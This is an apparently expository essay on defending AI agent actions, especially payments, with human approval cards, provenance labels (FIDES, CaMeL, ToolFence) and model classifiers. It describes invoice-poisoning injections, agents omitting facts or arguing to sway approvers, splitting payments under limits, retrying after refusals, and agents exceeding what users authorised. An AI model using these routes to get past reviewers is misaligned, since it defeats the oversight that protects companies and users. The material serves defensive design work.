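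People recognise names, but the bank uses account numbers, so the card should show both. The name should come from the company's ledger and not from the invoice, because whoever wrote the invoice chose the name on it. Kodathala and colleagues found a related weakness in AP2's sample card, which shows a name chosen by the merchant, while the signed mandate refers to the merchant's identifier. Two merchants could therefore look the same to the user. The ledger can also be wrong, as can the description files for hardware wallets, so the card should state where the name came from.

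**Decisive fields must appear in full.** A field is decisive if changing it could change the approver's answer. For a payment, these are at least the amount, currency, account and payee. They have to be visible without scrolling, and if one is too long for the screen, the server should refuse the payment. For an email, every recipient is decisive, including those who receive copies. ASU puts all recipients in the title. It shortens long texts but adds a warning and a button that shows the rest, and it replaces invisible characters with visible marks.

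Many banking apps show only the payee and the amount. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, 20 per cent of attacks got past a simulated approver who saw only those two fields, compared with 6 per cent for one who saw the full card. Many of the tested actions were emails, where the contents and the other recipients matter as much as the main address, so each tool needs its own list of decisive fields.

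An explanation from the model can be useful, for example by giving the reason for an unusual payment. It should come last, under a label that identifies the model as its author, and the approver should be able to decide without it. The tests were mixed on whether a label is enough. The explanation did no harm with language models, but it made the card ineffective for an approver who trusted the explanation. Leaving it out is safer for large payments.

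If the server can't decode what an action will do, the card should show a warning that the effect is unknown in place of the headline. Weng's results suggest that this rule is practical for typed tools but much less so for a general shell, where the warning would appear on most commands.

Kodathala and colleagues compared approval on a phone with approval in a trusted window on the agent's own computer. The results were the same in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver, and the other three differed because only the phone offered an option to allow similar actions. But the researchers never tampered with the computer's display, so their tests could not have shown the main benefit of a phone, which is that malicious software on the computer can't change the phone's screen. A company might therefore require a separate device above a certain amount and accept a trusted window below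 it.

A second screen adds less if it gets its information from the same source as the first. A hardware wallet decodes the transaction itself, but a phone that displays a page from the approval server will repeat any error the server makes. After the Bybit theft, Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommended that signers also run separate software on a separate secure computer and compare its digest with the hardware wallet's, byte by byte. For an unusually large invoice, a second employee could similarly look up the supplier's account in the signed contract and compare it with the card.

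### Two published patterns

CopilotKit's *Governed Action Approval UI*, a guide for developers adding agents to web applications, puts a one-line summary at the top of the approval card, with the exact arguments underneath. It describes two ways to supply them.

In one example, the developer's code pauses the run and writes the summary from the arguments, such as "Send an email to" followed by the address. This follows the rule that ordinary code should write the card. A payment version would need some work, because the arguments appear as raw data without names from a ledger, and long lines may need scrolling.

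In the other example, the model requests approval by calling a tool, and it supplies every field on the card, including the summary, the arguments and the policy's verdict on whether the action needs approval. The sample card approves the action automatically if the verdict is "allow", so a hijacked model could bypass human approval. The approval then goes back to the agent as a tool result, and the example doesn't check that the agent's next action matches the card. CopilotKit does advise developers to check the policy on the server before showing the card. The server should also supply the card's contents and execute the action from its stored copy.

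Amazon Web Services publishes a similar guide, Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025, last updated September 2026). For an ordinary tool, the dialog's title contains the tool's name, and the arguments go in an optional section that the user can expand. A company that used this layout for payments would ask "Allow pay_invoice?" and hide the account until employee-17 opened the details. The guide does not specify whether the developer or the model writes the short description under the title.

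Cloudscape's layout for single consequential actions suits invoice 731 much better. Its example is a request for approval to release a new version of a program, with the service, version and destination in separate labelled fields. A payment card could show the amount, account and supplier in the same places. Under the guide, developers should also not pre-select the approve button for risky actions. The card appears inside the conversation, surrounded by the agent's own messages. For a large payment, the company should therefore move it to a screen where the agent cannot write.

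## Attacks that remain when the display is accurate

Suppose an attacker alters invoice 731 to name account B. The agent reads the invoice and requests a transfer of EUR 4,180.00 to account B. The server stores the request, and the card shows account B in full. Employee-17 compares the card with the invoice, finds the same account on both and approves the transfer. The server then pays exactly what employee-17 approved, and the attacker gets the money.

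Stored parameters, signatures and an accurate card protect a request only after the model has made it. The model still chooses what to request, when to request it and what reasons to give. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists four reasons why an agent might attempt something harmful. It may go further than the user wanted while trying to help, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow injected text, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see the last of these in practice. An approver can rarely tell the cause from the request, so a defence has to work whatever the cause.

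### Labels on data: FIDES and CaMeL

The altered invoice is an example of parameter poisoning, in which untrusted material supplies a value for an otherwise legitimate call. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) classifies 85 of AgentDojo's 609 attacks this way. A list of permitted tools cannot stop them, because the agent uses the tool the user expects.

A provenance rule limits which sources may supply a field. For invoice 731, the company could require the account to come from the employee's request or the supplier ledger, and let the payment reference come from the invoice. The rule would then reject account B, because only the invoice contains it. AgentCap's rule for recipients works this way. Keeping a reliable record of where each value came from is difficult, because a model that has read an untrusted document can copy anything from it into its output.

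Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keep this record with labels. In the simplest version, each value has the label T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a result combines the labels of everything that went into it:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

Under the strictest policy, a call with serious consequences may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments have the label T. But once a model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes gets the label U, because nobody can tell which of the words it read influenced its output. An ordinary agent could therefore make no payments after reading such an email.

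Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by hiding untrusted values from the model. When a tool returns an email, FIDES stores the text and gives the model only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the text, so its decisions keep the label T. Developers can also set a separate rule for each field. In one example, the recipient of a message must have the label T, but the message itself may be labelled U.

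If the agent needs information from hidden text, FIDES queries a second model that has no tools. A developer can restrict the answer to yes or no, so an attacker who wrote the text can influence the plan by only one bit.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work in a similar way. One model sees the user's request and writes a program for the task. Another, without tools, processes the untrusted material. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks what CaMeL calls the capabilities of each value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of such systems, writes them as a pair:

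label = (sources, readers)

A CaMeL capability lists a value's sources, which are the places that influenced it, and its readers, which are the components that may see it. It is therefore a label on data rather than a permission token. A capability token for account B would let its holder pay that account, whereas a CaMeL capability on the text "account B" records that the text came from an invoice. The interpreter uses this record to decide whether a payment may contain the text.

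Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded. None succeeded once the software enforced the label policies, after the researchers had excluded cases that AgentDojo scored wrongly, such as calls that the policy had in fact blocked. The drawback was that agents finished fewer ordinary tasks, even when nobody attacked them:

| Tasks completed, no attack | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label policies | FIDES with label policies |
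|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the model's later output untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model that made fewer mistakes with the variables.

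The absence of successful attacks also depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use, and an attacker can exploit any field that the company wrongly marks as trusted.

### Field rules in ToolFence

ToolFence keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks each call as it arrives. Before the task starts, a separate model, which sees only the user's request and reviewed tool definitions, writes a list of permitted calls. It gives each field one of these rules:

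- attested: the value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted company record;
- derived: the value must appear in the output of a named tool, in this session;
- free: the agent may choose the value.

Ordinary code then checks every call against the list, the stage of the task and the number of uses left. If the agent needs a call that is not on the list, another model reviews the request and may add the call.

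Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with CaMeL on AgentDojo, using the model Qwen3-max:

| | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 55.2% | 45.2% | 62.1% |
| Average time, 200 cases | 6.3 seconds | 81.7 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

CaMeL took about 13 times as long as the undefended agent, because it repeatedly calls a model to write and rewrite its program. ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent. Li and colleagues developed ToolFence and ran both systems themselves, so the comparison may favour ToolFence, since developers tend to know their own system best. But *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents another rival to CaMeL, reports a similar pattern. In its tests, CaMeL blocked 99.3 per cent of attacks and completed far fewer tasks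 than the rival system.

Much of ToolFence's protection comes from its field rules. In a test on a different benchmark with Llama 3.3, removing them raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed.

These rules check where a value came from, not whether it is correct. If employee-17 writes "pay the account on invoice 731", ToolFence can mark the account as derived from that invoice. If the invoice has been altered to show account B, the payment passes because the account came from the source the employee named. ToolFence would block the payment if account B came from a different document.

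An attacker can also get a value into the user's request. In a test of 285 unauthorised calls, ToolFence's full set of rules let five through. All five came from one task, in which the request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. A user who believes a forged letter and types in its account number turns an untrusted value into a trusted one. Li and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of provenance rules.

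### When the untrusted source is right

A strict rule has the opposite problem when an outsider is entitled to decide the value. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines an AgentDojo task in which a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The notice announces an increase of 100, so the agent has to change a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. AgentDojo also plants some of its attacks in the file containing the notice.

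The researchers asked several defences whether they would allow the correct change and some wrong ones, with amounts of 12,000, zero and 0.01. These are the answers with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model behind each defence:

| Defence | How it decides | Correct amount | Wrong amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Labels on data | Refused | Refused |
| Progent | A list of permitted tools and arguments, written by a model for each task | Allowed | Allowed |
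| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | Allowed | Refused |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A model judges each call | Allowed | Refused zero and 0.01; 12,000 not tested |

CaMeL was safe but could not complete this task, because it could not use the only document that contained the new rent. Progent was useful but could still have allowed a serious error. The defences that used a model to judge each call gave the right answers, but this is only one task, and a model's judgement can be wrong. A forged notice with a plausible amount would probably have passed both.

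Approval by a person is useful in exactly these cases. The server can show a person where an untrusted value came from and ask about it instead of refusing it, for example "Account taken from the invoice, not from our ledger". Few tests of provenance rules have included an approver, so it is unknown how much this would help. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found no calls to an approval tool in 1,545 AgentDojo banking runs.

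### An independent supplier register

Employee-17 approved account B because they could compare the card only with the altered invoice. A supplier register provides a second source. Suppose the company confirmed account A by telephone when it signed the supplier's contract, and recorded it in the register under S-204. When the agent requests a payment to account B, the server looks up S-204, finds account A, and either refuses the payment or shows the difference on the card. The check works even if the invoice is convincing, because the attacker did not write the register.

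The register has to be independent of the invoices. If the company's agent fills in the register from each new invoice, it will copy account B from the altered invoice into the register too, and the server will compare account B with itself.

An attacker may target the ledger of supplier bank details. Suppose someone claiming to work for a supplier reports a change of bank, and a clerk enters the attacker's account. The approval card will then read "Matches our ledger" for every payment to that account. This makes the check harmful, because the approver now has a reason to stop looking.

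The company can reduce this risk by treating a change to the register as a consequential action with its own approval. Before approving the change, an employee should call the supplier on a number the company already had, since a number in the request may belong to the attacker. The card can also state how old the entry is, because a careful approver would be suspicious of "Account changed three days ago" but not of "Matches our ledger". None of this helps if the attacker has an accomplice at the supplier who answers the call.

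Even a correct register only shows that an account belongs to a known supplier. *Agent-Sentry* gives an email example in which the same address is the right recipient in one task and the attacker's target in another. Likewise, an agent could pay a registered supplier's invoice when the company does not owe the money. To prevent this, the server has to match the payment with an order and a delivery, and someone has to keep those records accurate as well.

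### Selective context and persuasion

A card can be complete and correct while the approver lacks a fact that would have changed the decision. Suppose a colleague has emailed that the goods on invoice 731 arrived broken and that the company should hold back payment. The agent has read the email but does not mention it. The card shows the right supplier and amount and account A, so employee-17 approves the payment. This is selective context, in which the agent presents true information that favours one answer and leaves out the rest. The omission may result from an attack or only from a poor choice of what to include.

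Costa and colleagues note that, under FIDES, an instruction in an email could still make the second model write an empty summary. The first model never reads that instruction and its plan stays the same, but the person who receives the summary learns nothing from it.

The server can collect a fixed set of facts for each kind of action, regardless of what the model mentions. For a payment, these could be open disputes, the delivery record and the latest payments to the supplier. This works only for facts recorded where the server looks. The colleague's complaint would appear if it were in the ledger, but not if it existed only as an email. Adding facts also makes the card longer, so an approver may skip the line that matters.

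The agent can add its own arguments, such as a claim that the supplier will stop deliveries tomorrow. Anthropic faced this problem when it built auto mode for Claude Code, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot "talk the classifier into making a bad call". It doesn't see tool results either, because they may contain injected text. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching agents that went too far when it was shown the withheld text. Those tests used a model as the approver, so they do not show how easily an agent's arguments would sway a person.

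If the text is hidden and an agent cancels a job by number, the classifier cannot distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. A human approver has the same difficulty when the card leaves out the agent's reasons.

### A large action in small parts

Suppose the company lets its agent make payments of up to EUR 500 without approval. Ten payments of EUR 480 would each stay under the limit, so EUR 4,800 could leave the account without anyone's approval. If the company required approval for every payment, the approver would see ten small payments that each look reasonable.

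To catch this, the server has to add up related payments and apply the limit to the total, using a shared record like the one described for advance approvals. With a limit of EUR 500 per supplier per day, the second payment would already need approval. Its card should show both the EUR 480 payment and the EUR 960 total.

The company has to decide which payments count as related. A total for each supplier misses payments spread over several suppliers, and a daily total misses payments spread over several days. A single total for all the agent's payments would catch both, but ordinary work would quickly reach the limit and the company would have to raise it.

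Many harmful combinations of actions involve no quantity that could be totalled. Reading a confidential report may be fine, and so may emailing an outside consultant, but an agent that does both may reveal the report. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a Cumulative Consent Ledger, which tracks which data went into each step and shows the reviewer what the pending action would complete. In this example, the card could state that the email contains text from a confidential file, which the reviewer couldn't see from either step alone.

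Reviewers who used the ledger approved fewer unsafe actions, understood the situation better and decided faster than reviewers who used a log containing the same evidence. The study was too small to confirm the difference in approvals, but the result is still plausible because a reviewer with a plain log has to reconstruct the combination from separate entries. The ledger still depends on someone first stating which combinations the user forbids.

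Attacks that unfold over a long task are also hard for software to stop. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their text over several records that the agent reads at different times. With Qwen3-max, 29.4 per cent of these attacks succeeded against ToolFence, compared with 76.3 per cent without a defence. Spreading the text made the harmful step look like a necessary part of the work, and the model that reviews missing permissions sometimes granted too much.

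### Repeated requests

An agent can also make a bad request again after a refusal. Suppose a reviewer catches each bad request with probability c, and each decision is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n requests gets through is

P = 1 − cⁿ

If a reviewer's chance c of catching a harmful request is 90 per cent, and each attempt is independent, an agent has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least one approved in two attempts (1 − 0.9²) and about a 65 per cent chance in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A reviewer who seems reliable on a single request is therefore weak protection against an agent that can keep asking.

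Independence is doubtful, and the real figure could be higher or lower. A reviewer who doesn't know that suppliers rarely change banks will overlook the same fault every time, while one who has just refused a payment to account B may look harder at the next one. A tired reviewer will catch less as the requests continue, and an agent may learn from each refusal which details to change. The table compares two of these possibilities with the independent case:

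| Assumption about reviewers | One bad request passes in two attempts | One bad request passes in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Each request has an independent 90% chance of detection | 19% | 65% |
| One reviewer in ten always overlooks the fault, and the others never do | 10% | 10% |
| Detection starts at 90% and falls by five percentage points per request | 24% | 98% |

A system can counter this by limiting the number of attempts. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If a reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the attacker has a 27 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts and an 88 per cent chance within 20. A payment server can be stricter and close invoice 731 to the agent after one refusal, until a person reopens it. That person should see the earlier refusal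 and its reason.

This depends on recognising that two requests are for the same thing, which is difficult when the agent rewords a call or uses a different tool. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and then watched the agent continue with another approach. They could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit the refusals were meant to set.

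### Habit and fatigue

Legitimate requests wear approvers down too. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high rate does not by itself show carelessness. But a user who always clicks "approve" is nearly always right, and so gets little practice at refusing.

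Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Another possible explanation is that users reject plans to improve them, whereas a routine command leaves little to improve.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. If people approving payments did no better, an attacker's first attempt would usually succeed.

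The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own money or systems. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and the prompt showed a command rather than a card with the decisive fields. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making auto mode the default. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall over the course of a session, since the stakes were the same at the beginning and the end.

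Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of agents misusing files in ordinary use and found that weak user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions went through without a prompt, typically because the user had turned prompts off, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

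A company can respond by asking for approval less often. If ordinary code blocks payments to unknown accounts and allows small payments to known suppliers up to a total limit, employee-17 will see only a few approval cards a week. Fewer prompts also give people fewer chances to notice something odd, so this works best for actions with fields that code can check.

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a model's decision. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 per cent. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user's words authorised the action. For instance, a request to clean up a set of changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people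 review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Approval by several people

A company can require two managers to approve every large payment. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, describe what such a rule guarantees. Let 𝒬ₓ be the collection of groups whose joint signatures authorise an action x. The authority cut is the size of the smallest group:

κ(x) = min |Q|, for Q in 𝒬ₓ

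If any one manager can approve an action, a single dishonest manager, or a thief with one manager's key, can produce a valid approval. An attacker would need the cooperation or keys of two managers if the policy required any two of three to approve.

The bound holds only if each manager controls a separate key, nobody can reuse old signatures or tamper with the software that checks them, and honest managers never sign a false claim that lacks support. An altered invoice breaks the last assumption, because two honest managers can both look at it, see account B on the card and sign.

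Zhu and colleagues tested the idea in October 2026 with language models and simulated signers. When an approval lacked the required signatures or had another defect, two of the four models still requested the action in 52.1 and 54.2 per cent of trials. The payment tool refused all of these requests, as its code required. In a separate test with Llama 4 Maverick, false claims always went through when the number of compromised signers reached the threshold, and never when it was lower. The researchers chose that model partly because it behaved as expected in a pilot, so the test confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how other models or human reviewers would behave.

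The benefit of a second honest reviewer depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of bad payments. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If approval requires any two of three such reviewers, 2.8 per cent of bad payments will get through, because the attacker needs only two of the three to make a mistake.

Now suppose that the agent chose the documents that both reviewers see, and that in 8 per cent of cases those documents hide the fault completely. Let h be this share, and m the chance that a reviewer misses a fault that the documents do reveal:

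both miss = h + (1 − h)m²

If each reviewer still misses 10 per cent of bad payments overall, m must be about 2.2 per cent. Adding the second reviewer then reduces the share that gets past review from 10 to about 8 per cent, and a third could hardly reduce it further.

Anthropic's experiment shows some dependence of this kind between people and a model. Its published counts imply the following results for the 1,053 dangerous commands:

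| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Six is a small number, but the gap suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

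Reviewers help most when they use different evidence. For invoice 731, one manager could check the card against the supplier register, while the other finds the order and asks the warehouse whether the goods arrived. The second manager should do this before seeing the first manager's decision. The extra work takes time, so a company will probably require it only for its largest payments, and an attacker can then keep each request below the threshold.
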